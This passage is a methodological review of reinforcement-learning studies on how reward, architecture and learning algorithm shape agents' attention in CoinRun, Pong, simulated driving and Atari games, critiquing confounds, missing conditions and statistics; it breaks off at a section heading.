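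Either design needs several runs per agent because runs of the same algorithm differ. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023) give two reasons for this in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*. The agents start with different random weights, and they then learn from different data because chance and their own actions lead them to different states. When the researchers trained 30 copies of one agent in a simple maze, the best and the worst performed very differently.

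The agents should also play about equally well. In *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2020), the attention of PPO agents on Atari games depended more on simple image features early in training and later shifted towards objects associated with reward. So an agent that has learned a game would probably attend to different things than one that hasn't, even if both had the same network and reward.

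Finally, all agents should see the same test frames, like the fixed set that Beylier and colleagues use. Otherwise an agent may seem to ignore an object only because it never gets far enough to see it.

### Main effects and interactions

A factor's main effect is the average change in the outcome when that factor changes, taken over all settings of the other factors. Two factors interact if the effect of one depends on the setting of the other. Suppose an experiment measured how much of the screen agents attend to, with these invented results:

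| | No bonus | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 30% | 32% |
| Transformer | 31% | 39% |

Replacing the convolutional network with a transformer adds 1 point without the bonus and 7 with it, so the main effect of architecture is the average, 4 points. The bonus adds 2 points to the convolutional network and 8 to the transformer, so its main effect is 5 points. The interaction is the difference between 8 and 2, or 6 points. A researcher who started from the convolutional agent without a bonus and changed one factor at a time would have measured 1 point for the transformer and 2 for the bonus. Adding these effects, they would have predicted 33% for the transformer with a bonus, but it scored 39%.

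The bonus has the larger main effect here, but that doesn't show that reward matters more than architecture in general, because the size of a main effect depends on how much the researcher varied the factor. A much stronger bonus might have had a larger effect, and so might a different pair of networks. Similarly, height looks more heritable in a population where everyone has a similar diet, because diet then explains little of the variation. CoinRun belongs to Procgen, a collection of 16 games with computer-generated levels. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019), which introduced Procgen, reports that a small convolutional network common in Atari research almost completely failed to train, whereas larger convolutional networks learned. Architecture can therefore have a huge effect even when all the networks are convolutional.

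### Five agents and two bonuses

In CoinRun, the player starts at the far left of a level and has to reach a coin at the far right, past saws, enemies and chasms. Pandev trained each agent for 1 million steps on 10 levels. The DQN and PPO agents learned from the game's reward alone. The ICM, RND and Transformer-RND agents also received an exploration bonus, of the type given in their names.

ICM stands for intrinsic curiosity module. It gives the agent extra reward for reaching states that it failed to predict. An encoder φ turns each frame into a list of numbers, and a forward model predicts the next list from the current one and the agent's action. In Pandev's version, the bonus is

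r = (β/2) · ‖φ̂(sₜ₊₁) − φ(sₜ₊₁)‖²

where φ̂ is the prediction and β is 0.015. If the forward model predicts (1, 2) and the encoder then produces (1, 4), the squared error is 4 and the bonus is 0.0075 × 4 = 0.03.

*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) introduced ICM, which trains the encoder together with an inverse model that infers the agent's action from two consecutive encodings. The encoder therefore has to keep what the agent's actions change. Nothing in this training makes it keep details such as leaves moving in the wind, which would otherwise remain unpredictable and attract the agent indefinitely. The paper sets the size of the bonus with one constant and the balance between the inverse and forward models' training losses with another. Pandev uses β for both, with a training loss of L_inv + βL_fwd, where L_inv is the inverse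 model's loss and L_fwd is the forward model's. Changing the strength of the bonus would therefore also change how the encoder learns.

RND, or random network distillation, comes from Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. It uses a target network, whose random weights never change, and a predictor, which learns to reproduce the target's output on the frames that the agent meets. The bonus is the predictor's error:

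r = ‖f_pred(sₜ) − f_tgt(sₜ)‖²

The predictor's error is low on familiar frames and high on new ones, so the bonus shrinks as the agent returns to the same places. Burda and colleagues illustrated this with handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on zeros mixed with varying numbers of another digit, and its error on that digit fell as the number of examples rose.

The size of this bonus varies widely between games and over time, so Burda and colleagues divide it by a running estimate of the standard deviation of the returns it produces. Pandev's formula has no such scaling, and the paper doesn't give the weight of either bonus relative to the game's reward. If ICM changes an agent more than RND does, that may only be because its bonus was stronger.

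The paper also does not state which learning algorithm the ICM and RND agents used. It divides its agents into DQN and "PPO variants", which suggests that both used PPO. But when it discusses on-policy agents, which learn only from the experience of their current policy, it lists only PPO and Transformer-RND. Neither bonus requires PPO. Pathak and colleagues used ICM with an older actor-critic method called A3C, and *When should agents explore?* (2021) added RND to a value-based agent. The contrasts below assume that both agents used PPO.

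### The results

| Trained agent | Grad-CAM coverage (%) | Path entropy | Silhouette score | Davies-Bouldin score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 28.1 | 3.73 | 0.28 | 1.46 |
| PPO | 31.5 | 4.01 | 0.34 | 1.18 |
| RND | 33.0 | 4.38 | 0.39 | 1.02 |
| Transformer-RND | 35.2 | 4.67 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| ICM | 37.6 | 4.91 | 0.46 | 0.83 |

Coverage comes from Grad-CAM maps and is presumably the share of the frame they highlight, though Pandev doesn't define it. The other columns come from an autoencoder, a network that compresses each frame into 32 numbers and tries to rebuild the frame from them. Entropy describes how varied an agent's path through the game was. The silhouette score compares each frame's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other cluster, and higher values mean better-separated clusters. The Davies-Bouldin score divides the spread within clusters by the distance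 between them, so lower is better.

Pandev concludes that curiosity leads agents to attend to more of the screen, explore more widely and form better-organised representations, and that the transformer combines wide attention with compact representations. Pandev also claims that on-policy agents shift their attention more during training, and attributes this to the tight loop between updating the policy and collecting new data. Readers can't check this claim, because the paper proposes a measure of how fast attention changes but gives no values for it. Because PPO alone had weaker clustering, the paper suggests that on-policy learning may need a better architecture or a stronger bonus to form good representations.

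The differences between selected rows show how much each change might have contributed:

| Change | Coverage (points) | Entropy | Silhouette | Davies-Bouldin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding a transformer to RND | +2.2 | +0.29 | +0.03 | −0.11 |
| Adding RND to PPO | +1.5 | +0.37 | +0.05 | −0.16 |
| Adding ICM to PPO | +6.1 | +0.90 | +0.12 | −0.35 |
| Replacing DQN with PPO | +3.4 | +0.28 | +0.06 | −0.28 |

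ICM had the largest effect on all four measures. Replacing DQN with PPO had the second-largest effect on every measure except entropy, where it had the smallest. The transformer had a larger effect than RND on coverage, but a smaller one on the other three measures. So if ICM represents "reward", reward had a larger effect than architecture on every measure, but if RND represents it, the result depends on the measure.

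Averages over groups of agents are even less reliable. Average coverage is 35.3% for the three agents with a curiosity bonus and 29.8% for the two without. This 5.5-point difference can't be attributed to curiosity alone, because the first group contains the only transformer and the second contains DQN. This is confounding, which the standards organisation ASTM defines as combining the effects of different factors "indistinguishably". Adding RND to PPO, the closest comparison to a change in reward alone, raises coverage by only 1.5 points.

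Even the most similar pairs of agents may differ in more than one respect. The PPO agent collected 256 steps of experience per round of training, and the transformer agent collected 512. If the RND agent also collected 256, comparing it with the transformer agent can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of the amount of experience per round.

A bonus can also change the agent's network and what it is trained to predict. In *When should agents explore?*, the agent with RND needed a second set of outputs to predict its future bonuses. The paper warns against comparing this agent directly with one that lacks those outputs, because the extra prediction task can influence what the network learns. Burda and colleagues likewise gave their PPO agent a second value output. Pandev doesn't mention whether the RND agents had one, or whether the ICM agent's policy shared its encoder with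 the curiosity module. If the encoder was shared, the inverse model helped train the representation that the policy used.

### The missing agent

PPO, RND and Transformer-RND fill three of the four places in a design that crosses the network with the bonus. A transformer trained with PPO and no bonus would fill the fourth. If its coverage were x, the main effects would be

architecture: (x + 35.2)/2 − (31.5 + 33.0)/2 = x/2 − 14.65

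RND: (33.0 + 35.2)/2 − (31.5 + x)/2 = 18.35 − x/2

If x equals the convolutional agent's coverage with RND (33.0), the main effects of architecture and RND are both 1.85 points. Architecture has the larger main effect if x is higher, and RND does if x is lower. Pandev didn't train the agent whose coverage is x, so the comparison can't show which matters more for coverage.

The missing agent also determines the interaction, which is 33.7 − x. If x is 33.7, the two effects add up. If x is 31.5, the transformer increases coverage only in combination with the bonus. If x is 35.2, RND does not change the transformer's coverage. The published figures are consistent with all three cases. A strong interaction is plausible, because Malegaonkar and colleagues crossed memory architectures with exploration bonuses and found that some architectures benefited far more than others.

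### How much could be chance?

Pandev calls the trends "consistent and reproducible" but reports neither the number of seeds nor error bars, so each row may describe a single run. If coverage has a standard deviation of σ across seeds, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of √2 · σ, or about 1.4σ. The transformer's 2.2-point difference is at least twice that only if σ is no more than about 0.8 points. The limit is about 0.5 points for RND's 1.5-point difference and 2.2 points for ICM's 6.1-point difference, so ICM's effect is the least likely to be due to chance.

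More seeds would relax these limits. With five seeds per agent, the standard deviation of the difference between averages would fall to about 0.6σ, and the transformer's effect would stand out for any σ up to 1.7. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) give guidelines for choosing the number of seeds and warn that the usual tests can misjudge the risk of error when the data violate their assumptions.

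*Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* found that attention was consistent across repeated runs, which is some reason to expect a small σ. But that result comes from different games and a different measure, so it's weak support for effects as small as 1.5 or 2.2 points.

The five agents rank in the same order in every column, but the columns don't confirm that order independently, because they all describe the same training runs and the last three depend on the same recorded frames. One unusual run could shift an agent's values in every column.

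A better design wouldn't have taken very much computing time. Each run took 8 to 9 hours on a consumer graphics card. Training each of two networks with no bonus, with RND and with ICM gives six combinations. Five seeds of each would take 30 runs, or ten to eleven days on the same card.

### DQN never learned the game

DQN's rewards stayed low and flat throughout training. Pandev blames the rarity of rewards in CoinRun, but DQN's settings are another possible cause. When Cobbe and colleagues trained Rainbow, an improved version of DQN, on Procgen's games with Rainbow's default settings, the agents struggled to learn anything beyond trivial behaviour. Performance improved greatly when the researchers ran eight workers in parallel and averaged their gradients, without any exploration bonus.

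A low score in CoinRun also makes an attention map hard to interpret. Cobbe and colleagues trained a policy that couldn't see the screen, and it still scored 5 out of 10. An agent with a similar score may make little or no use of the image. Its saliency map would then be poor evidence of how value-based agents distribute their attention once they can play. The 3.4-point difference between PPO and DQN may come from the algorithm, from the failure to learn, or from both. Pandev made maps at five points in training, from the untrained network to step 995,000, so it might have been possible to compare DQN with an earlier PPO checkpoint of similar skill.

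PPO and Transformer-RND had the highest and most stable rewards. But PPO came fourth on all four measures of attention and clustering, while ICM came first on all of them and was not among the best-performing agents. Broader attention and cleaner clusters evidently didn't accompany better play.

Every agent also trained for only 1 million steps. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 25 million steps on 200 levels even for the easy version of their games, and *Do Agents Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2024), which also stopped at 1 million, describes this as "far below" the recommended amount. Ten training levels are few enough to memorise, at least in part. Cobbe and colleagues found strong overfitting to small training sets, and their smallest had 100 levels. Pandev reports no results on unseen levels, so the differences between agents may concern how they begin to memorise ten levels rather than how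 they play CoinRun in general.

### Wide, narrow or diffuse?

Pandev describes the transformer's attention as wide but also reports that it had the lowest attention spread. Both could be true if spread meant something other than breadth, such as the distance of the highlighted points from their centre, but Pandev neither defines the measure nor gives its values. Pandev calls DQN's attention "narrower" in the introduction and "diffuse" in the results, although its coverage was the lowest of all. ICM had the highest coverage, yet its attention supposedly became increasingly precise, focusing on platform edges and collectible objects.

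High coverage can mean that an agent takes more of the relevant objects into account, or that it is less selective. An attention profile across the coin, the enemies and the background would help distinguish the two.

Other claims have similar gaps. The text says Transformer-RND explored most widely, but ICM has higher entropy, which is the closest thing to a measure of exploration in the table. The text also reports that Transformer-RND had the best Calinski-Harabasz score, another measure of clustering. DQN scored high on it too, despite having the worst clusters by the other two measures. Pandev suspects that DQN's representations were compact but poor in content. Without the Calinski-Harabasz values, it's hard to tell how much the measures disagree.

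### The autoencoder is not the agent

The clustering scores (entropy, silhouette and Davies-Bouldin) describe the latent space of an autoencoder that isn't part of the agent, although Pandev treats them as evidence of how well each agent represents the game. Pandev trained a separate autoencoder for each agent to compress each frame the agent had collected into 32 numbers and then reconstruct it. The autoencoder never received the agent's activations, so the scores can be computed from the recorded frames alone.

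These columns therefore describe what the agents saw. An agent that gets further records more varied scenes than one that keeps dying near the start. Procgen also varies the backgrounds, so the clusters might partly correspond to different levels. ICM could score highly for these reasons even if its network stored no more about the game than PPO's did. Likewise, the blurry reconstructions of DQN's frames show only that an autoencoder reconstructed those frames poorly, although Pandev takes the blur as a sign of poor encoding by the agent.

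The scores may still reflect a real effect of reward, since a bonus is meant to send agents to more varied states. But a study of the agents' representations would have to record the policies' own hidden layers while all five agents process the same frames, then compare those layers with probes or CKA. If Pandev kept the trained weights, the agents would not need further training.

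## Does changing only the reward change what an agent attends to?

The CoinRun comparison couldn't isolate the effect of its exploration bonuses, but two other experiments come much closer to changing only the reward. Both suggest that the reward affects what an agent attends to. In a custom version of Pong, Beylier and colleagues found that agents shifted their attention to a second ball when hitting it earned points. In June 2026, Benabdelouahad and colleagues reported that simulated driving agents attended to their planned route far more under some rewards than under others. The evidence from Pong is stronger because it comes from 50 agents per reward, whereas the driving study measured attention in only one.

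### Three games of Pong

Beylier and colleagues trained A2C agents on three versions of Pong, using the same convolutional network and settings each time. The versions differ in whether there is a second ball and what it pays:

| Game | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline Pong | +1 for scoring, −1 for missing it | none |
| Distractor Pong | same as Baseline | pays nothing |
| Dual Pong | same as Baseline | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

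The two balls start in the middle of the screen and move towards the same side, one upwards and one downwards, so the agent has to choose which to hit first. Both return to the middle when a player scores with the first ball. The opponent's paddle follows only the first ball.

In Dual Pong, the second ball is the easier source of reward. The agent earns reward as soon as it hits the second ball, while the first ball must also get past an opponent that follows it. If reward shapes attention, Dual agents should attend to the second ball more than Distractor agents do, and they might even prefer it to the first.

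Beylier and colleagues first reported the experiment in their 2024 paper on attention-oriented metrics, where they measured attention on 150 frames from ten episodes of play. In those frames, dual agents only slightly preferred the second ball. The later study, which uses a fixed set of frames, describes the result more strongly, as a shift of focus to that ball.

### From the scoreboard to the paddle

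Beylier and colleagues first followed ten agents per game through training. In all three games, the agents attended first to the displayed scores, then to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to their own paddle. Attention to their own paddle came late and coincided with better play. Early on, the agents barely distinguished between the two balls or between the two paddles. The reward therefore seems to have had little influence on the order in which objects became important, but it did affect which ball eventually received more attention.

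The comparison at the end of training included 50 agents per game. Distractor agents concentrated on the first ball and Dual agents on the second. ANOSIM, the rank-based test of whether groups of attention profiles differ, gave R = 0.97 and p = 0.01 for these two games. It ranks all 4,950 pairs of agents from smallest to largest distance. The 2,500 pairs from different games ranked on average about 2,400 places higher than pairs from the same game, out of a maximum possible difference of 2,475. So almost every agent was closer to the others trained on its own reward than to those trained on the other one. Baseline agents were excluded from the test because their game has no second ball.

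In the 2024 paper, Beylier and colleagues also recorded which combination of objects each important unit in the last hidden layer used. In every game, most of these units used the balls alone or the balls and one of the paddles. So the reward changed which ball mattered most, but not the kinds of combinations the network used.

The preference for one ball also held when the researchers used gradients, SmoothGrad or blurring instead of layer-wise relevance propagation, although the difference was smaller. These three methods assigned much more attention to the agent's displayed score. Beylier and colleagues suspect this is an artefact, because the score is near the top wall and, when the paddle moves there, a blurry saliency map may assign the paddle's importance to the score.

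The agents did use the displayed scores, however. In 2024, Beylier and colleagues gave 50 Dual agents the same choices between the balls with every combination of scores from 0 to 20 for the opponent and 0 to 40 for the agent. The scores affected the agents' choices in different ways, even though the agents had the same reward and paid similar attention to the balls. One group mostly hit the first ball until its own score approached 40, then tended to switch to the second. The game ends at 41 points, so these agents may have learned that scoring again would stop the reward from the second ball. Another group switched depending on whether the opponent had more or less than 10 points.

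### Which ball does the agent hit?

In the forced-choice test of Beylier and colleagues, both balls reach the agent's side at the same moment in each of the 100 trials. The balls are farther apart than the paddle is long, so the agent can hit only one. In the later study, 20 trained agents per game took this test, and they most often hit the ball they had paid the most attention to.

This shows that the profiles reflect something about how the agents play, and makes it less likely that the difference between the games is an artefact of the saliency method. It doesn't prove that attention to a ball caused the agent to hit it, since the reward could have produced both.

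Beylier and colleagues also report that the preferences persisted when they swapped the balls' colours, though they give details only for attention, not choices. They trained 20 new agents per game with the colours swapped, and Distractor agents still attended more to the first ball and Dual agents to the second. However, the agents see the game in greyscale, where the usual conversion formula gives the original colours, nearly white for the first ball and yellow for the second, brightness values of 236 and about 226 out of 255. The swap therefore hardly changed what the agents saw, although such a small difference in brightness was never very likely to explain their preference.

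### Why attend to a ball that pays nothing?

Distractor agents kept attending to the second ball even though it gave them no reward. In the forced-choice test they sometimes hit it, which in a real game would have made them miss the first ball and lose a point. Beylier and colleagues (2024) concluded that the agents had not learned to ignore the second ball completely.

The similarity of the two balls probably explains much of this. A convolutional filter that detects the first ball also responds to the second, because they have nearly the same brightness. Whatever the agent learns about the first ball therefore carries over to the second, unless the network learns to tell them apart. It could do so using the small difference in brightness, the balls' movements, or which ball the opponent's paddle follows.

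The training signal also gives the agent little reason to learn the difference. The agent loses a point for chasing the second ball only when the paddle can't get back in time for the first, so most of the time it gets no error signal that would train it to ignore the second ball.

A third possibility is that the agent has to look at both balls to tell them apart, so some attention to the second ball would be useful. But this wouldn't explain why the agents hit the wrong ball. A version of Distractor Pong with a large, dark second ball could test the first explanation. If attention to the second ball dropped sharply, the agents had been attending to it mainly because the two balls looked alike.

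### The balls also moved differently

Distractor Pong and Dual Pong differ in their dynamics as well as their reward. In Distractor Pong the second ball bounces off both paddles, while in Dual Pong it passes through the opponent's. The agents therefore learned from different sequences of positions. Beylier and colleagues describe the games as visually identical but with different rewards, but the games look identical only in still frames.

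This probably doesn't account for the main result. If the second ball earned no points, its ability to pass through a paddle would give an agent no reason to prefer it to a ball that did. Still, R can be high even when the difference is small, so a minor effect of the dynamics could have helped raise R towards 1. Training another group of agents on Distractor Pong with a ball that passes through the opponent would show whether it did.

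### Three rewards for driving

Benabdelouahad and colleagues studied a more realistic task, driving, with a different kind of network. They trained their agents in V-Max, a framework for simulated driving based on real traffic recorded by Waymo. The agents learn with soft actor-critic, an actor-critic algorithm that uses a replay buffer. Their network is a Perceiver, a type of transformer in which a small set of learned queries attends to a much longer input. Here, 16 queries attend to 280 input tokens: 5 for the agent's own car, 40 for other vehicles, 200 for the road, 25 for traffic lights and 10 for points along the planned route.

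The three agents received these rewards at every time step:

basic = −collision − off-road − red light

minimal = basic − 0.2 · off-route + 0.2 · progress

complete = minimal + 0.2 · comfort − 0.1 · speeding − 0.2 · max(0, 1 − TTC/1.5)

Each word equals 1 if the event occurs in that step and 0 otherwise. TTC (time to collision) is the number of seconds until the car would hit another vehicle if both kept their current speed. The last term subtracts 0.2 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.12 at a TTC of 0.6 seconds and nothing above 1.5 seconds.

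The agents had similar accuracy scores on the benchmark, averaging 96.7%, 97.3% and 97.4% over three seeds, so large differences in skill are unlikely to explain the differences in attention. The developers of V-Max supplied the basic and minimal agents, and Benabdelouahad and colleagues trained the complete one with the same setup.

### Attention to the route

The attention here consists of the weights in the Perceiver's first attention layer, added up by category:

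| Reward | Route | Road | Scenarios tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 7.1% | 63.2% | 3 |
| Minimal | 33.5% | 42.7% | 50 |
| Complete | 16.4% | 52.1% | 50 |

If attention were spread evenly over the tokens, the route would receive 3.6% of it. The minimal agent gave the route more than nine times that share, and the basic agent gave it about twice that share, even though the basic agent earned no reward for following the route.

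The basic and minimal agents differ as one would expect if reward guides attention, but the basic agent drove in only 3 scenarios. It crashed in two of them despite its accuracy of almost 97%, which suggests that these scenarios were unusually difficult for it. The choice of scenarios can matter a great deal. In the table, the basic agent gives the road 20.5 points more attention than the minimal agent does, but in one scenario that all three agents drove, the difference was 7.4 points.

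The comparison of the minimal and complete agents uses 50 scenarios each, but it's harder to interpret. Benabdelouahad and colleagues write that attention to the route follows the navigation reward. Yet both agents receive the same navigation reward, and one attends to the route twice as much as the other. The complete agent's reward adds three other terms. Attention weights sum to one, so anything that makes the rest of the scene more important takes attention away from the route.

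They credit the collision-time penalty with moving attention to other vehicles and the road. However, other vehicles gained only 1.4 of the 17.1 points that the route lost, while the road gained 9.4 and the agent's own car and the traffic lights gained the other 6.3. The comfort and speeding terms could have caused some of this shift, since smooth driving also depends on the shape of the road. Adding the three terms one at a time would show which of them moved attention.

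### Why pooling time steps misleads

Benabdelouahad and colleagues also asked whether an agent attends more to other vehicles when a collision is closer. They calculated risk as 1 − TTC/3, where TTC is the shortest time to collision with any vehicle, and limited the result to between 0 and 1. They compared risk with attention using Spearman's correlation, which compares ranks and equals 1 if the two always rise together.

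The obvious method is to put the time steps of all drives into one pool, but drives differ in ways that can hide the relationship. Take two invented drives:

| Drive | Risk at three moments | Attention to other vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet street | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 6%, 7%, 8% |
| Busy junction | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 3%, 4%, 5% |

Attention rises with risk within each drive, so the correlation in each is 1. If we pool the six moments from both drives, the correlation is −0.54, because the junction is riskier overall but has many other things to attend to.

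The within-episode method calculates a correlation ρ for each drive, converts each ρ to z = arctanh(ρ), averages the z values, and converts the mean back with tanh. The arctanh conversion, called the Fisher z-transform, stretches the scale near 1 and −1, where differences in ρ are compressed. For correlations of 0.1 and 0.9, the method gives an average of 0.66 instead of 0.5.

For the complete agent, the correlation was 0.088 when pooled across all 3,676 time steps and averaged 0.291 within episodes (95% confidence interval 0.125 to 0.442). In a separate check, controlling for the number of nearby vehicles lowered the correlation only slightly, from 0.262 to 0.247.

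The within-episode method is the right one for this question, but the two figures exaggerate how much difference it makes. The pooled correlation of 0.088 includes all 50 scenarios, whereas the within-episode average of 0.291 covers only the 31 in which risk varied substantially. Some of the increase may come from leaving out the other 19, and pooling the same 31 scenarios would show how much. The paper also reports that 81% of the individual correlations were significant, which is probably too high because successive steps are a tenth of a second apart and far from independent.

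A positive correlation shows that an agent reacts to risk, but it doesn't show that the agent learned to do so from its particular reward. The minimal agent, which had no collision-time penalty, reacted in much the same way. In the 16 scenarios where the complete agent responded most clearly, its attention to other vehicles rose from 3.9% at low risk to 6.8% at high risk. The minimal agent's rose from 2.5% to 4.6%, a larger relative increase. The agents may have learned this response from the penalty for actual collisions alone, which all three shared.

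### Watching other vehicles when nothing is happening

The more interesting difference is in attention before any danger appears. Benabdelouahad and colleagues call a step calm if its risk is below 0.2, which means the nearest collision is more than 2.4 seconds away. In 16 of the 26 scenarios with enough calm steps, they found that the complete agent attended more to other vehicles during those steps than the minimal agent did. They call this extra attention a vigilance prior.

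The collision-time penalty is zero during all of these calm steps, because it applies only once the time to collision falls to 1.5 seconds. It could still influence attention during these steps, because the critic predicts future penalties, and information about other vehicles helps it do so well before the penalties occur. Training with the penalty could therefore lead an agent to attend more to distant cars.

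The evidence for this effect is weak, though. In the other 10 scenarios the difference was absent or reversed. If each scenario were equally likely to favour either agent, 16 or more of the 26 would favour the complete agent about 16% of the time. The paper reports an average increase of 151%, but this figure covers only the 16 scenarios that showed the effect. It also depends on very small baselines. In one scenario attention rose from 0.6% to 4.2%, an increase of 564%, while a larger rise in another, from 7.7% to 14.4%, was an increase of only 86%. Averaged over all phases of all 50 scenarios, the complete agent gave other vehicles 5.6% of its attention and the minimal agent 4.2%, an increase of a third.

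The complete agent paid more attention to other vehicles but was not safer in these scenarios. Eight of its 50 drives ended early because it collided or left the road, while none of the minimal agent's did.

### Opposite reactions to the same scenario

Benabdelouahad and colleagues make their boldest claim about scenarios in which the two agents react to risk in opposite ways. The first example they discuss doesn't fit that description, because the correlation between risk and attention to other vehicles was +0.77 for the complete agent and +0.76 for the minimal one.

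In two scenarios in the supplement, the correlations for the two agents had opposite signs. The complete agent had +0.61 and the minimal agent −0.39 in one, and they had +0.30 and −0.46 in the other. A third pair, +0.62 and −0.08, is closer to a reaction in one agent and none in the other. The paper suggests, but doesn't test, that the minimal agent looked at the road to plan a way around the danger, while the complete agent had a habit of watching vehicles.

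The paper reports 5 reversals among 16 scenarios that were chosen because the complete agent had a strong positive correlation in them. A second agent would probably have had lower correlations in those scenarios even if the reward had no systematic effect. The complete agent also had negative correlations in 5 other scenarios.

### One agent per reward

Because the three driving agents started from the same seed, Benabdelouahad and colleagues argue that only the reward could have caused the reversals. The shared seed gives the agents the same initial weights, but their training still diverges, as it would for two agents with the same reward and different seeds. Without measuring how much such pairs differ, the researchers can't tell whether the gap between 33.5% and 16.4% is large or within the normal variation between seeds.

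Pong agents with the same reward had very similar attention profiles, which is some reassurance. That result comes from a different network, algorithm and measure of attention, so it supports large effects in the driving study, such as the one on the route, better than small ones. A direct check may take little work, because the accuracy figures are averages over three seeds. Trained copies of each agent therefore seem to exist already, and someone would only need to measure their attention.

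The agents also saw different scenes during the test, because each drove its own course. An agent that stays closer to the car ahead has more reason to watch it. Benabdelouahad and colleagues acknowledge this and report that the difference in calm phases was present from the first step. The first step is better evidence than later ones because each simulation begins with one second of recorded driving, so the agents have not yet steered and their inputs should be the same. Comparing attention on the first step of all 50 scenarios, or replaying the same recorded drives to every agent, would remove the problem.

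### Related experiments that change or measure something else

Other relevant experiments from 2025 and 2026 don't combine a change in reward alone with a measure of attention. In *FoAViS* (2026), a vision system with a sharp centre of view and a blurry periphery learned where to look and developed different gaze patterns for different tasks. Gaze is a literal form of attention, but changing the task changes more than the reward.

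Beylier and colleagues observed a similar shift within a single task, in which agents controlled a simulated arm to reach for a joystick and park a remote-controlled car. Early in training, when most of the reward came from moving the arm towards the joystick, the agents attended increasingly to signals from their joints and muscles. Later, when more of the reward came from parking, they attended increasingly to vision. The timing is consistent with an effect of reward, but the agents were also becoming more skilled and reaching new situations, which could also explain the shift.

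*Predictive Objectives Discard Exogenous Control-Relevant Features* (2026) removes that second difficulty, although it measures representations instead of attention. The study trains networks to predict their own future representations, using data from an agent that acts at random. The environment has features that matter for the reward and features that don't, and the agent can control some of them. In networks trained without reward, a linear probe had chance-level accuracy (51%) on a relevant feature that the agent couldn't control. Networks trained with an added reward signal retained the relevant features but not the irrelevant ones. Because the agent acted at random, the reward signal couldn't have changed which states it visited, so the signal must have worked through the training error. The result comes from three seeds in a simple environment.

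That network discarded what was irrelevant to the reward, while the Distractor agents kept attending to a worthless ball. These results are compatible because the Pong agents had to tell apart two objects that looked almost the same.

Reward may also matter less for some representations. In *From Memories to Maps* (2025), a transformer learned to find rewards in new environments from the experience in its input. In grid worlds, its representations of places were much the same whether or not that experience contained a reward, but reward affected them more in tree-shaped mazes. However, this experiment varied the reward in the trained network's input, not the reward used to train it. *From Sparse to Dense* (2025) varied the training reward. A recurrent agent's hidden states settled faster when rewards were rare at first and frequent later than when they were frequent throughout. This result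 concerns the speed of learning and doesn't show what the agents learned to notice.

A more direct approach rewards attention itself. *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives models that process images and text a reward between 0 and 1. The reward is high when the models' attention weights fall on meaningful parts of an image and low when the weights are diffuse or fall on blank areas.

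Evidence is mixed on whether rewarding attention improves performance. In *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026), models trained with an attention reward alone performed about as well as models also rewarded for correct answers, while rewarding only correct answers brought marginal gains. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (2025) replaced a reward for accurate perception with one for attention to the image and kept everything else the same. Performance improved little or not at all, and on some tasks it got worse. The results may differ because *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* rewarded the overall share of attention on the image, whereas *Do MLLMs Really See It* found much larger gains when it rewarded attention only at the most informative words of the answer.

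## Do value-based and policy-gradient agents attend to different things?

The Pong agents in the reward experiment all learned with A2C. Beylier and colleagues also varied the learning algorithm while keeping the network and reward the same. On four Atari games, each algorithm produced a different pattern of attention. In Breakout, the value-based agents (DQN and QR-DQN) attended mostly to the bricks, while the policy-gradient agents (A2C and PPO) attended to them much less. But a further test in the same paper suggests that much of DQN's attention to the bricks comes from its replay buffer, so learning values is at most part of the explanation.

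### Four algorithms on four games

The researchers trained ten agents per algorithm on each of four games (Breakout, Pong, Space Invaders and Ms. Pacman), for a total of 160 agents. Throughout training, they tracked each agent's attention profile, which is the agent's saliency summed over each object. In Breakout, the objects were the ball, the agent's paddle, the bricks and the displayed score.

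Early in training, the algorithm made little difference to what agents attended to. In Breakout, all four kinds of agent quickly shifted their attention from the bricks and the displayed score to the ball and the paddle, before their scores noticeably improved. Attention was also broadly similar across algorithms in the other three games, with small exceptions such as in Pong, where A2C agents initially attended more to the opponent's score than the others did.

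Later the agents diverged. In Breakout, DQN and QR-DQN returned to the bricks and eventually gave them about 60% of their attention, compared with about 20% for A2C and PPO. DQN's attention to the bricks rose earlier than QR-DQN's, at about the time DQN's score levelled off near 200. The other three algorithms reached about 400.

DQN played worse than A2C and PPO, so its attention might differ from theirs only because it had learned less. QR-DQN is a better comparison because it scored about as well as A2C and PPO. It still gave the bricks three times as much attention as they did, so weak play can't fully explain the difference.

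Using test frames from A2C agents doesn't seem to explain the difference either, because attention measurements on fresh frames showed that DQN and QR-DQN also came to depend on the bricks.

### Two families or four algorithms?

ANOSIM, a rank-based test of whether groups of profiles differ, separated the algorithms in every game, with R = 0.80 in Pong, 0.88 in Space Invaders, 0.90 in Breakout and 0.93 in Ms. Pacman (p = 0.01 each time). These R values are high, but the test had four groups, so they don't directly compare value-based with policy-gradient agents.

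The four measured R values show that algorithms also differ within at least one of the two families. The 40 agents in each game form 780 pairs, of which 180 share an algorithm. If only the family mattered, A2C and PPO profiles would differ only by chance, as would DQN and QR-DQN profiles. Even if the two families were completely separate, the 180 same-algorithm pairs would then share the lowest 380 ranks with the 200 pairs that combine A2C with PPO or DQN with QR-DQN. The same-algorithm pairs would have an average rank of 190.5, against 450.5 for pairs with different algorithms, and R would be (450.5 − 190.5)/390 = 0.67. All four measured values are well above this.

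The bricks are also the only clear example of an object that the two families attend to differently. For the other games, Beylier and colleagues mainly report that the profiles differ, without identifying an object that value-based agents prefer. In Ms. Pacman, they tracked the player, the ghosts, the lives, the fruits and the score, but not the dots that the player eats for points. Looking for the same pattern in the dots would be a natural next step, because they also disappear one by one and show how much reward is left.

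### Recolouring the bricks

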